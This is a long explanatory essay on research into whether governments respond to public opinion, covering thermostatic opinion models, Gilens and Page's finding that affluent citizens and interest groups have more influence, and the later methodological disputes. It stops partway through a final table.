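The fall in support after a budget increase, like the reaction of mood to liberal laws, counts against the idea that policy creates its own support. The increase may have persuaded some people, but not enough to outweigh the opposite reaction.

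But people could react this way even to a government that ignored them, just as a thermostat keeps signaling for heat when the furnace is broken. Wlezien saw signs that American officials only partly followed public demand, which drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. He argues that if officials had responded only to public demand, demand would have returned to balance much faster. Measuring how much they responded requires the policy equation.

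### Britain, Canada and the United States

In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien tested both sides of the model in three countries and nineteen policy domains, such as American defense and British health care. They found that the public adjusts its demand as policy changes and that policymakers respond to changes in demand, but that both effects vary by domain and country.

An earlier working paper, also titled *Degrees of democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2004), gives detailed estimates for sixteen domains. Soroka and Wlezien assembled polls that used nearly the same question in each country. The American data run from the mid-1970s to the turn of the century, the British from the late 1970s to 1995, and the Canadian from 1984 to 2002. Where pollsters had skipped a year, Soroka and Wlezien estimated opinion from the years on either side. They measured policy by actual spending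 because Britain and Canada don't publish appropriations figures. Officials have only limited control over what agencies end up spending, so this choice makes responsiveness harder to detect.

The table shows their estimates for each domain, with the public's reaction to spending in the middle column and g, the government's response to demand, in the right-hand column. Money is in billions of each country's own currency, adjusted for inflation. Parentheses mark estimates that are not statistically different from zero at the 5 percent level.

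| Domain | Change in net support for each extra billion spent | Change in spending (billions) for each extra point of net support |
|---|---|---|
| US defense | −0.21 | 0.47 |
| US welfare | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| US health | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| US education | −0.40 | 0.17 |
| US environment | −1.67 | 0.12 |
| US cities | −1.19 | (0.05) |
| UK defense | −15.0 | 0.029 |
| UK health | −3.97 | 0.036 |
| UK education | −5.56 | (0.031) |
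| UK transport | (−3.30) | (0.011) |
| Canada defense | (−3.63) | (0.026) |
| Canada welfare | −1.24 | 0.35 |
| Canada health | (−0.38) | 0.08 |
| Canada education | (−0.52) | (0.029) |
| Canada environment | −6.27 | (0.007) |
| Canada transport | (−1.94) | (−0.021) |

The raw numbers for Britain and the United States are not comparable, because a billion pounds was a far larger share of the British defense budget than a billion dollars was of the American one. In both countries, though, a swing of about 22 points in net support changed annual defense spending by 3 to 4 percent of the average budget.

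In the United States, the government responded to demand in every domain except cities. In Britain, the public reacted strongly to spending on both health and education, but only health spending clearly responded to demand. The Canadian results are harder to explain. Canadians reacted to environmental spending, but the government did not measurably respond. On health, the government responded to demand, but the public did not measurably react to spending. The estimate for Canadian defense is especially fragile because it comes from a model without a time trend, and the public's reaction changed sign when Soroka and Wlezien included one.

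The American results also depend on whether the policy equation includes public debt. Soroka and Wlezien expected governments to cut spending when debt was high. When they included debt in the American equations, the response of defense spending to demand fell from 0.47 to 0.09 and was no longer significant. The responses for welfare, health and the environment got smaller but remained significant. They kept debt in the British and Canadian equations but left it out of the American ones, partly because it appeared to increase domestic spending, which made little sense, and partly because it was closely related to which party was in power. The American defense result is more secure for appropriations, which responded to demand even when debt was included.

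### How quickly demand disappears

The most useful figures for a baseline come from combining the domestic programs in each country. For each extra point of average net support, American domestic spending rose by $1.395 billion the next year. Each extra billion lowered net support by 0.219 points. Multiplying the two gives 0.306, so about 31 percent of any new demand disappeared in a year. The currencies cancel out, so the result can be compared across countries.

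The same calculation gives 29 percent for Britain and 9 percent for Canada. At those rates, half of a new demand would be gone after about two years in the United States and Britain, and after about seven in Canada.

These estimates are rough. The policy equations use only 25 annual observations for the United States, 18 for Britain and 13 for Canada. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the product of the coefficients has a standard error of about 6 percentage points for the United States, 11 for Britain and 5 for Canada. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the United States and Canada, but it could explain the difference between Britain and Canada.

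Combining programs also changes the results for Britain. The response of total British domestic spending to average demand was 0.133, while the responses for health, education and transport add up to only 0.078. Soroka and Wlezien suggest that British governments treat the programs as partial substitutes. When people want more public services, ministers might put money into hospitals one year and schools another. A study of education alone could miss this and conclude that the government was not responding to public demand.

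### How political institutions affect the response

Soroka and Wlezien expected federalism to make it harder for people to keep track of policy. In Britain during these years, the national government made nearly all major spending decisions. In Canada, provinces run most of the large social programs with some federal money, so a citizen who hears that Ottawa has cut health funding may not know whether the local hospital will get less.

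To test this, they separated the part of each program's spending that moved with other social programs from the part that moved on its own. Britons reacted to both parts for health and education, so they seem to have noticed changes in those specific programs. Canadians clearly reacted to the shared movement, but showed signs of following a program's own budget only for welfare. Americans were in between. This fits the theory about federalism, although the measure makes a reaction to the shared movement easier to find.

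Soroka and Wlezien expected the separation of powers to make government more responsive to the public. A British or Canadian cabinet controls the legislature most of the time. If it spends more than the public wants, its own members of parliament have few ways to correct it short of bringing it down. In the United States, Congress can change what the president proposes, and it has altered presidents' defense requests in ways that brought the final budget closer to public preferences. The American government did respond in more domains than the other two, but they acknowledge that with only three countries, other differences could explain the pattern.

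Later work covers more political systems. In 2012 Wlezien and Soroka argued that coalition governments respond less to changes in opinion between elections, and that the response weakens as the number of parties grows. Coalition partners often negotiate a program at the start of the term, and changing it means renegotiating. They may also react differently when opinion shifts, because they have different voters. Spending data supported the argument. They also found that governments respond more when the executive and the legislature balance each other. Maedgen and Wlezien confirmed both findings in 2024. Having to win over a separately elected legislature therefore seems to keep policy closer to changing opinion, while having to win over coalition partners seems to slow the response.

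How quickly a government adapts to changes in public opinion is a separate question from how closely its policies match what people want (congruence). Some researchers argue that coalitions are closer to the median voter just after an election because they average the positions of several parties. A coalition could therefore start with better congruence than a single-party government but adapt more slowly when the public changes its mind.

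The public also reacts to spending by individual American states. Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, found that when a state spends more on education or welfare, its residents want less additional spending, even after accounting for federal spending. Both this reaction and state policy's response to opinion depended on how salient the issue was. Federalism may make the signal less clear without eliminating it. More recent work, including Kustov (2025), adds to the evidence that policy moves demand in the opposite direction.

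### What "too little" does not tell us

In the American data, net support for spending (the percentage of people saying "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much") averaged 57 points for health, 54 for education and −32 for welfare between 1976 and 1999. If people were satisfied with spending when the two percentages were equal, these averages would mean that Americans wanted far more spending on health and education than they were getting, and far less on welfare.

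But the wording of a question can shift the answers by a large amount. Majorities say that the government spends too much on "welfare" and too little on "the poor". Nobody knows whether either question has its neutral point at zero, so researchers cannot use net support to measure congruence. The wording does not affect g as long as it shifts the answers by the same amount every year.

People can also answer the question by asking for more spending on everything. Support for spending falls when people are told it would mean higher taxes, cuts elsewhere or more debt. A government that raises spending by less than the polls suggest people want may be closer to what they would choose if they had to balance the budget. If people became more worried about taxes but gave the same answers to the spending question, a government that held back spending would look less responsive than before, even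 though it was doing what voters wanted.

A positive g also does not prove that officials react to opinion, because a foreign crisis could make both the public and the government want a larger military.

Opinion behaves like a thermostat on only some issues, as the separate moods for specific policies showed. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner (2021) argue that it does so on partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about. But on what they call issues of cultural shift, changing social values move opinion in one direction over the long term.

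Same-sex marriage shows why the thermostat would fail on such an issue. Asking whether same-sex couples should be able to marry is different from asking whether the government should do more for them. A supporter has no reason to change her answer to the first question once same-sex marriage is legal, so support can keep rising after the law changes. A researcher who expected support to fall might conclude that the public had not noticed the new law, even though people could be fully aware of it and pleased with it.

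## Gilens and Page: median-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups

Policy mood and net support for spending both combine the answers of everyone in a survey. If policy follows such an average, officials may be responding to all citizens about equally, or only to a group whose opinions happen to move with everyone else's. Martin Gilens assembled data that could help distinguish these possibilities. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), he and Benjamin Page, a co-author of the 1983 study of opinion shifts, used the data to compare the influence of people with average incomes, affluent people and interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on what the federal government does.

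Page and Shapiro, Stimson, and Wlezien all tracked changes in public opinion and looked at what happened to policy next. Gilens and Page instead compare issues with one another. They never observe a group changing its mind, so they base their conclusions about influence on how support differs between issues such as a tax cut and a treaty.

### The surveys and the interest-group index

The data consist of 1,779 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002. Each question asks whether people favor or oppose a specific change in federal policy, such as raising the minimum wage or sending troops to Bosnia. Gilens coded the outcome as 1 if the government made the change within four years of the survey and 0 if it did not. Four years is a short time for a large reform.

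Gilens wanted to know what people at particular points in the income distribution thought, but pollsters record income in broad brackets that differ between surveys. For each question, he therefore fitted a quadratic curve relating support to income and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. On 451 questions from surveys with identical income brackets, his estimates differed from the observed percentages by only about 2 percentage points on average.

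People at the 90th income percentile are comfortable but not rich, with a household income of about $135,000 in 2010. They disagree with median-income people on some important subjects. For example, between 55 and 60 percent of median-income respondents favored cutting capital gains taxes, compared with more than 65 percent of affluent respondents. More than 65 percent of median-income respondents supported a constitutional amendment to permit school prayer, compared with less than 60 percent of affluent respondents.

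Median-income and affluent citizens usually want similar things, though. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)*, a summary of his book for the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Gilens reports that preferences differed little by income on about half the proposals. The gap between median-income and affluent respondents was more than 10 points on only 322 of the 1,779 questions, or 18 percent. Only questions with a gap, large or small, can provide evidence about which group has more influence, because a proposal that both groups like equally would pass or fail regardless of which one officials listened to.

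To measure the position of interest groups, Gilens used a list of 43 powerful organizations and industries, which he built from *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" rankings of Washington lobbies. He searched congressional testimony, news reports and the groups' own websites for their positions on each proposal. A group counts as strongly for or against a proposal that touches one of its core concerns, and as somewhat for or against other proposals on which it took a side. The index is:

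Net alignment = ln(StFav + 0.5·SwFav + 1) − ln(StOpp + 0.5·SwOpp + 1)

StFav and SwFav are the numbers of groups strongly and somewhat in favor, and StOpp and SwOpp are the numbers strongly and somewhat opposed. If six groups are strongly in favor and none is opposed, the index is ln 7 − ln 1, or about 2. Because of the logarithm, each additional group on the same side counts for less than the one before. The first group strongly in favor adds 0.69 to the index, and the eleventh adds 0.09.

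The index counts groups without regard to how hard they lobby or how much they spend. This caused an obvious problem on abortion. The only two organizations on the list both opposed abortion, even though abortion rights groups had donated almost three times as much to federal candidates and parties. Gilens adjusted the abortion scores by hand but made no such adjustment for other issues, so the index may misjudge those on which a few groups do most of the lobbying.

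### What a comparison of issues can establish

Comparing issues provides far more cases than following a nation over time. *The Macro Polity* covers 22 Congresses, while Gilens covers 1,779 proposals. Comparing issues also reveals disagreements that a general index would hide. Affluent Americans tend to be more conservative than others on economic policy but more liberal on abortion, gay rights and foreign aid. Gilens points out that these differences cancel out in a broad measure of liberalism, so the affluent could look like everyone else on average.

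The disadvantage is that issues differ in many ways besides their popularity. For example, Gilens compares an air strike, which the president can order alone, with a health insurance law, which needs Congress. The table, from Gilens's book, shows how much these differences matter. The last two columns give a proposal's estimated chance of adoption when 20 or 80 percent of the public supports it.

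| Issue area | Proposals | Share adopted | Chance at 20% support | Chance at 80% support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy and national security | 428 | 54% | 33% | 72% |
| Economic policy | 389 | 36% | 15% | 52% |
| Religious and moral issues | 161 | 24% | 5% | 42% |
| Social welfare | 399 | 22% | 10% | 31% |

An unpopular foreign policy proposal was slightly more likely to pass than a very popular social welfare proposal. A group that mostly wanted changes in foreign policy would therefore often get what it wanted and seem influential, even if officials ignored its views.

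Gilens addressed this by analyzing each area separately. In all four, outcomes were more closely related to the preferences of the affluent than to those of median-income respondents, so the mix of issue areas can't explain the main result. But the separate analyses do not remove differences between proposals within an area, such as the different obstacles that a tax cut and a new regulation face. If the affluent happen to favor economic changes that are easier to enact, they will look more influential than they are.

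### Getting what you want without causing it

How often a group gets its way can be a misleading measure of its influence. Gilens shows why with an invented set of 16 proposals, four of which the government adopts.

| | Proposals favored | Favored and adopted | Proposals opposed | Opposed and adopted | Group gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 10 of 16 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 10 of 16 |

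Both groups get their way on ten proposals. But a quarter of the proposals group B favors pass, and so do a quarter of those it opposes, so its support makes no difference to a proposal's chances. It gets its way on ten only because it opposes most changes and the government rejects most of them.

American policy also has a strong status quo bias, meaning that the government tends to leave policy unchanged even when a majority wants change. In Gilens's statistical model, a proposal with 20 percent public support has a 19 percent chance of adoption, and one with 80 percent support has a 43 percent chance. In the raw data, the government adopted 48 percent of the 240 proposals that at least 80 percent of respondents favored. Even proposals with support above 90 percent had only about a 60 percent chance of adoption.

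These figures show responsiveness as well as status quo bias, because popular proposals are about twice as likely to pass as unpopular ones. Moving from minority to majority support makes little difference in itself. In the raw data, adoption barely rises with support over a wide middle range, and most of the increase comes where a large majority favors or opposes a proposal. In his fitted model, an increase in support from 45 to 55 percent raises the chance of adoption only from about 28 to 32 percent.

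Some of this bias comes from the many veto points in American government, and interest groups add to it. *The influence of elites, interest groups and average voters on American politics*, a summary of the 2014 article by The Journalist's Resource, reports that groups took a position on 1,357 of the proposals. Most groups opposed the change in 55 percent of these cases and favored it in 36 percent. The book's data also suggest that groups are better at blocking changes than at getting them adopted.

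A group can also get the policies it wants because a more influential group wants them too. This coincidental representation is central to Gilens and Page's argument. Median-income citizens often get the policies they want, and Gilens and Page ask whether these citizens would still get them if affluent citizens wanted something else.

### The 2014 model

Gilens and Page set out to test four theories of American politics. In majoritarian electoral democracy, average citizens control policy through elections. In economic-elite domination, people with substantial wealth or income do. The other two theories are forms of pluralism, in which organized groups compete for influence. Majoritarian pluralism holds that the groups together represent citizens fairly well, while biased pluralism holds that business groups prevail. Earlier researchers had usually tested such theories one at a time. Gilens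 and Page put the preferences of all the main actors into a single equation:

Adoption = a + b₁·M + b₂·A + b₃·G + e

M is support among median-income respondents, A is support among affluent respondents and G is the interest-group index. The coefficient b₁ measures how much more likely a proposal is to pass when median-income respondents support it more, while affluent support and interest-group positions stay the same. If average citizens have influence of their own, b₁ should be positive.

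Gilens and Page convert support into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the share in favor to the share opposed. This gives extra weight to changes near the ends of the scale, where opinion appears to matter most. They then rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1, so its coefficient is the difference in the chance of adoption between that measure's lowest and highest observed values.

The main difficulty is that M and A are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 1,779 questions. Gilens and Page argue that this figure is too high because both measures come from the same survey questions and therefore share some errors. In 1981, for instance, one pollster asked only whether people favored selling AWACS surveillance planes to Saudi Arabia, while another version of the question first gave arguments for and against. If a wording raises support by several points at every income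 level, it makes the income groups look more alike than they are.

Gilens used sets of differently worded questions about the same policy to estimate how large such errors are and how far the income groups share them. He then removed the estimated errors from the variances and correlations used in the regression. The correction lowers the correlation between median-income and affluent support from 0.94 to 0.78. Affluent support accounts for 88 percent of the variation in median-income support before the correction, which leaves little variation for separating the two groups' influence, and 61 percent after it. The result therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that errors in this limited set of questions are typical of the other questions. Later critics have disputed the correction and other parts of the analysis, most recently Enns (2026) in *How a Methodological Choice Confused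 a Generation of Research*.

Gilens and Page first entered each measure into the equation alone and then entered all three together.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient when entered alone | Coefficient when entered together |
|---|---|---|
| Median-income respondents | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent respondents | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The coefficient for median-income respondents falls from 0.64 when entered alone to 0.03 when all three predictors are entered together, while the other two coefficients barely change. The 0.78 correlation between median-income and affluent support can explain this drop. If support varies by similar amounts in the two income groups, a one-point rise in median-income support typically comes with a 0.78-point rise in affluent support. Multiplying 0.78 by the affluent coefficient of 0.76 gives 0.59, and adding the direct effect of 0.03 gives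 0.62, which is almost the entire 0.64. On this account, proposals that median-income citizens like do pass more often, but only because affluent citizens tend to like them too.

With the other two measures held constant, the estimated chance that a proposal is adopted rises from about 18 percent when one in five affluent respondents favors it to about 45 percent when four in five do. The chance stays near 30 percent whether few or most median-income respondents are in favor. For interest groups, it rises from 16 percent when they are strongly opposed to 47 percent when they are strongly in favor. Gilens and Page also analyzed business groups and mass-membership groups, such as unions, separately and found that business groups had almost twice the influence.

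Together the three measures account for only 7.4 percent of the variation in outcomes (R-squared of 0.074), so most of what determined whether a particular proposal passed is missing from the model. The relationships are not necessarily trivial, because each proposal either passes or fails, and knowing its chance of passing usually still leaves the outcome uncertain. If half of all proposals had an 18 percent chance of passing and half had a 45 percent chance, knowing which was which would account for only about 8 percent of the variation.

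### The case for unequal influence

The strongest evidence comes from an analysis that does not require the statistical correction. Gilens selected the 322 proposals on which support among median-income and affluent respondents differed by more than 10 points, and ran a separate logistic regression of adoption on support for each group. The coefficient was 0.47 for affluent respondents and −0.01 for median-income respondents. On proposals where the gap was less than 5 points, the coefficients were 0.50 and 0.48. These coefficients are not on the same scale as the 2014 ones. The apparent influence of median-income citizens therefore disappeared when they disagreed with the affluent, whose own apparent influence barely changed.

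Gilens tested whether the middle class loses these disputes because the affluent and the poor are united against it. He looked at 192 proposals on which poor and median-income respondents agreed with each other but differed from the affluent by at least 10 points. Adoption was still related to the preferences of the affluent (0.54), and not measurably to those of the poor (0.03) or the middle (0.06), but with so few proposals the margins of error for the three groups overlap. Even respondents at the 70th percentile, who earn well above the median, showed no statistically significant influence when they disagreed with those at the 90th.

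Gilens also tested explanations other than political inequality. Differences in "don't know" answers and in how strongly people held their views did not account for the pattern, although officials might reasonably pay less attention to people without firm opinions. Agreement among the affluent, which might have made their wishes clearer, was no higher than in other groups. At each income level, at least two-thirds of respondents agreed on about half the questions. Education mattered somewhat, but much less than income.

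The apparent influence of the affluent does not seem to come from interest groups that happen to share their views. The positions of interest groups were nearly unrelated to public preferences overall, including those of the affluent. Groups and the public tended to agree on social welfare and disagree on gun control and the environment. When Gilens added the interest-group index to his analysis of all 1,779 proposals, the coefficient for the affluent stayed at 0.49. On the 322 proposals with large preference gaps, it fell from 0.47 to 0.38, a difference that could be due to chance.

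He concludes that the affluent and interest groups influence policy through separate channels. The table shows the estimated chance of adoption for different combinations of their positions. In the table, "strongly" means two standard deviations from the average.

| Position of interest groups | Affluent strongly opposed | Affluent strongly in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 10% | about 34% |
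| Neutral | 15% | 55% |
| Strongly in favor | 23% | 75% |

When the affluent and interest groups want different things, either can usually keep policy as it is, which helps explain why so many popular proposals fail. The table doesn't separate the affluent from everyone else. A version for median-income respondents would look similar but show a weaker effect of opinion, because the model behind it includes only one income group at a time.

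Gilens and Page also argue that their measures understate the influence of economic elites. They observe the preferences of average citizens directly, but use people at the 90th income percentile as a stand-in for the wealthy. The limited evidence on rich Americans suggests that their preferences differ from those of the middle class in the same direction as the preferences of the affluent, but by more. An imperfect stand-in tends to make elite preferences look less important. Because the groups' preferences are correlated, it also attributes some of the elite's influence to average citizens, whose estimated influence is still close to zero.

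This argument may also apply to the affluent. Page and Gilens wrote in 2017, in a passage that Enns quotes, that they suspected "a tiny group within the affluent" of wielding much of the influence they had detected. If they are right, a typical household at the 90th income percentile may also have little influence of its own, and may get its preferred policies because richer people share its views. The coefficient of 0.76 would then measure how closely the views of the affluent match those of the people with real influence. The same surveys reach too few rich people to test this.

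### Stronger and weaker versions of the claim

The three main publications differ in how strong their claims are. In his 2005 article *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness*, Gilens used an early version of the data and found a moderately strong relationship between what the public wants and what the government does, along with a strong status quo bias. He also found that when income groups disagreed, outcomes reflected the preferences of the affluent and had almost no relationship to those of the poor or the middle class.

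Gilens makes a broader claim in the introduction to his 2012 book, writing that under most circumstances the preferences of the vast majority appear to have "essentially no impact" on policy. The evidence in the book is more specific. Before accounting for affluent opinion, policy does vary with median-income opinion, and the chance of adoption rises from 21 to 42 percent as support among median-income respondents goes from 20 to 80 percent. For the affluent it rises from 17 to 45 percent. The difference between the two groups is modest overall but larger when they disagree.

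The estimates are also too imprecise to show that median-income citizens have no influence. One regression in the book includes all three income groups and corrects for shared error. Its coefficients are 0.51 for the affluent and 0.08 for the middle group, with a standard error of 0.10 for the latter. The 95 percent confidence interval for the middle group therefore runs from about −0.12 to 0.28, and its upper end is more than half the estimate for the affluent. The evidence that median-income citizens have less influence than the affluent is stronger than the evidence that they have none.

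Gilens reports important exceptions, including social welfare, where outcomes were still related to median-income preferences when income groups disagreed. He attributes this to powerful allies such as AARP (the lobby for older Americans) and the teachers' unions, which often want the same things as people on lower incomes. If so, median-income citizens may again be benefiting from other groups' influence, although AARP's influence presumably comes partly from its millions of members.

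In presidential election years, policy was at its most responsive to every income group, and the increase was largest for the poor. In the first years after the presidency changed parties, responsiveness rose for the affluent, rose much less for the middle class and did not rise for the poor. A fixed inequality in influence would not produce this pattern, which suggests that officials pay more attention to ordinary voters when an election is near, as theories of electoral accountability predict.

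Gilens studies responsiveness in terms of whether the government adopts a policy, not how agencies carry it out, and he measures the opinions people express rather than the policies that would serve them best. His measure can also be high when the government does very little. If a deadlocked Congress passed only a few laws and all of them were popular, adoption would be closely related to public support, even though Congress hadn't adopted most of the policies people wanted.

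## The dispute over what Gilens's data show

Critics mostly accept Gilens's data, which he made public, but dispute his and Page's conclusion that average citizens had almost no influence on federal policy between 1981 and 2002. They argue that the 1,779 survey questions cannot support this conclusion because median-income and affluent Americans want nearly the same things. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens had little influence for AI systems to take away later.

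### Separating two groups that mostly agree

Affluent support accounts for 88 percent of the variation in median-income support, so researchers can use only the other 12 percent to test whether median-income citizens have influence of their own. For that test, the 1,779 proposals provide about as much information as 207 proposals on which the two groups' opinions were unrelated. Gilens and Page's correction for shared survey errors lowers the correlation between the two groups' support from 0.94 to 0.78, which raises the equivalent number of proposals to about 700.

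The political scientist Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that even the corrected correlation made Gilens and Page's main result unreliable. He generated artificial datasets that resembled the real one, including the 0.78 correlation, but set the true coefficient for median-income support at about 0.4, more than half that for the affluent. He then ran a regression like Gilens and Page's on each dataset. In more than 20 percent of the datasets, the estimate for median-income citizens was 0.05 or less, which Gilens and Page would have treated as essentially zero.

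Gilens replied in 2016 that correlation between predictors widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimates. The standard error of 0.08 that he and Page reported already includes this effect. The resulting 95 percent confidence interval for the median-income coefficient runs from about −0.13 to 0.19, well below 0.4.

He also found two faults in the simulation. Bashir computed each policy outcome as a continuous number and then converted it to yes or no, which reduced the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. He then kept only datasets in which each predictor, entered alone, had a coefficient close to the one in the real data. About 95 percent of the datasets failed this test, and in the rest the median-income coefficient averaged only 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, the regression recovered the true value on average and gave an estimate near zero in fewer than 1 percent of trials.

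Gilens has the stronger argument. Bashir's 20 percent comes from an unusual set of datasets in which the influence of median-income opinion happened to look weak. If anything, the many datasets he discarded suggest that a true coefficient of 0.4 would seldom produce data like Gilens's, although confirming this would require knowing how many datasets pass the same test when the true coefficient is 0.03. But both men took the corrected correlation of 0.78 as given, and the standard error of 0.08 does not include uncertainty about the correction itself.

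### How much depends on the correction

Without the correction, Gilens and Page's regression gives a coefficient of −0.93 for median-income citizens and 1.66 for the affluent. Taken literally, the first figure means that a proposal is less likely to pass when more median-income citizens support it. Gilens and Page considered both figures implausible and blamed errors shared by their measures of the two groups' preferences.

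To estimate those errors, Gilens found 161 sets of similar questions that pollsters had asked in the same year. He compared how closely the income groups' answers moved together when the groups answered the same version of a question and when they answered different versions. He attributed the whole difference to shared error, and it equaled 17 percent of the covariance between median-income and affluent support. Reducing 0.94 by 17 percent gives 0.78.

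Enns argues that 17 percent is too high, because some of the difference between answers to paired questions comes from real opinions. In one of Gilens's pairs, the first question asked about making violations of privacy a criminal offense, and the second about laws that could put offending companies out of business. Support for the second was 13 to 16 points lower at every income level. People may have thought that closing companies was too harsh, but Gilens's method counts the drop as error. Opinion may also have changed between two surveys in the same year. Enns also cites sampling error, but it can push such an estimate up or down, so it makes the 17 percent uncertain without making it too high.

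He then reran Gilens's regression for low-, median- and high-income citizens with 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. Low- or median-income support had a significant positive coefficient in only 12 percent of them, so these corrections seldom made ordinary citizens appear influential. Another 44 percent gave a significant negative coefficient, which Gilens himself regards as a sign that something has gone wrong.

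The choice of which errors to correct matters even more. Each income group's measure contains random error of its own, besides the errors that the groups share, and Gilens also estimated this random error. The table shows Enns's results for the 2014 model with each correction.

| Errors corrected | Median-income respondents | Affluent respondents | Interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors, as in the 2014 article | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
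| Random errors | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 0.45 |

Correcting for random errors alone reverses the conclusion about who has influence. The figures in the last row are impossible, because a coefficient of 1 already means that a proposal goes from no chance of adoption to certainty. Yet that row should be the most realistic, since both kinds of error surely exist. Only the estimate for interest groups is stable, because their positions are only weakly related to public opinion at any income level.

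### Counting wins when majorities disagree

Another way to avoid these problems is to count who gets their way instead of using regression. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this with the same 1,779 proposals in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of median-income and affluent respondents took the same side on 1,594 of them (89.6 percent) and disagreed on the other 185.

| Who favored the proposal | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
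|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a median-income majority | 78 | 20 | 58 | 26% |
| Only an affluent majority | 107 | 40 | 67 | 37% |

The affluent won 98 times, with 40 proposals they favored passing and 58 they opposed failing. The median-income group won 87 times. Branham and colleagues call this result nearly a coin flip, and the difference from an even split is not statistically significant. They conclude that inequality between the groups is limited.

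But if neither group had any influence, we would expect the median-income group to win more often than the affluent, not an even split. The government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals, or 32 percent. If every proposal had had that chance regardless of who favored it, the median-income group would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. The median-income group would have had the advantage because its majorities more often opposed the change, and the status quo usually prevails. Of its 87 actual wins, 67 were proposals that failed.

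The adoption rates of 37 and 26 percent take account of this advantage. Branham and colleagues report that the difference is significant (p = 0.05). They appear to have used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09.

Their figures for three income groups show a larger difference. The government adopted 35 of the 91 proposals that only the affluent favored (38 percent), and 11 of the 54 that both poor and median-income majorities favored and the affluent opposed (20 percent). A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty if the proposals were independent, but some are not. Bashir noticed that at least nine questions concern NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and that each counts as a separate victory for the affluent.

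Dividing the proposals at 50 percent support also discards information. A proposal supported by 51 percent of one group and 49 percent of the other counts as a disagreement, while one with 90 and 55 percent support counts as an agreement. In Gilens's data, a proposal's chances of adoption don't change abruptly at 50 percent support, so there is little reason to treat these cases so differently.

Even when majorities of the affluent and the median-income group agreed, proposals did better if the affluent were the more favorable group. When both majorities were in favor, the government adopted 44 percent of the proposals that the affluent liked more and 35 percent of those that the median-income group liked more. When both were opposed, it adopted 28 percent of the proposals that the affluent disliked less and 17 percent of those that the affluent disliked more.

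Policy ended up somewhat further to the right than it would have if the median-income group had won every dispute with the affluent, by less than one conservative policy a year. Branham and colleagues could classify 166 of the 185 disputed proposals as liberal, conservative or neither. Over the objections of median-income majorities, the affluent got 15 conservative policies and 8 liberal ones, including access to the abortion pill RU-486. Median-income majorities got no conservative policies that the affluent opposed.

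### Whether coincidence is good enough

If the two groups usually get the same results, median-income citizens may not mind whom officials listen to. *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), part of Enns's exchange with Gilens, extends this argument to proposals on which the groups' support differs a good deal. Enns points out that two groups can support a set of policies to different degrees and still rank them in the same order. For example, nonvoters are 8 to 14 percent more supportive than voters of five redistributive policies, but both groups put a higher minimum wage first and government health insurance second. A government that had time for only one of these policies would raise the minimum wage whichever group it followed.

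Enns found that median-income and affluent Americans rank proposals similarly, with a correlation of 0.68 even among proposals where their support differs by more than 10 points. He also calculated each proposal's chance of adoption under an imaginary government that ignored the affluent and responded to median-income citizens as strongly as the real one seems to respond to the affluent. About two-thirds of these chances fell within the margin of error of those under the real government. But the margins are wide because there are so few proposals, so a proposal's chance could change noticeably and still fall within them.

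The ranking argument is also strongest when a government can enact only a few policies. If the government has time to pass everything with majority support, a law that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another want will pass or fail depending on which group the government follows.

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that policy does not match middle-income Americans' preferences often enough to satisfy them. Enns answered that he had never said they were satisfied, only that they should be about as satisfied as the affluent. Both can be right, because status quo bias frustrates middle-income and affluent Americans alike. By Bashir's count, the government adopted 47 percent of the changes favored by at least 80 percent of median-income respondents and 52 percent of those favored by at least 80 percent of affluent respondents.

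For a study of influence, though, the causes of policy matter more than whether citizens get what they want. When representation is only coincidental, policy matches citizens' views without responding to them, and the match would end if the affluent changed their minds.

### Simpson's paradox

Gilens's analysis of the 322 proposals with preference gaps of more than 10 points did not depend on the disputed correction. On those proposals, adoption was related to affluent support but not to median-income support. Enns argues in his 2026 article that selecting proposals in this way creates Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within each of two sets of cases disappears or reverses in the combined data.

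An invented example with four policies shows how this can happen. Each row stands for many similar proposals, and the last column gives the share the government adopts.

| Policy | Median-income support | Affluent support | Who likes it more | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | Affluent | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | Affluent | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | Median-income | 20% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | Median-income | 30% |

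Between policies 1 and 2, and between policies 3 and 4, 20 more points of median-income support go with 10 more points of adoption, a slope of 0.5. But when all four policies are combined, median-income support appears to make no difference, because average adoption is 30 percent whether support is 30, 50 or 70 percent.

The two pairs have the same slope but different intercepts. At 50 percent median-income support, the government adopts 40 percent of the proposals that the affluent like more than median-income citizens do, and 20 percent of those they like less. The proposals that the affluent like more have the higher intercept but tend to have lower median-income support, so a single line through all four points is flat. They also have higher affluent support, so the line for affluent support stays steep.

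Enns finds this pattern in Gilens's data and uses two methods to remove it. The first, matching, discards proposals until those that the affluent like more and those they like less have the same spread of support. The second keeps every proposal and estimates a separate intercept for each set. The table shows the resulting coefficients, including those from a parallel comparison of poor and affluent respondents on 723 proposals. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically different from zero.

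| Comparison | Group | Gilens's method | After matching | With separate intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
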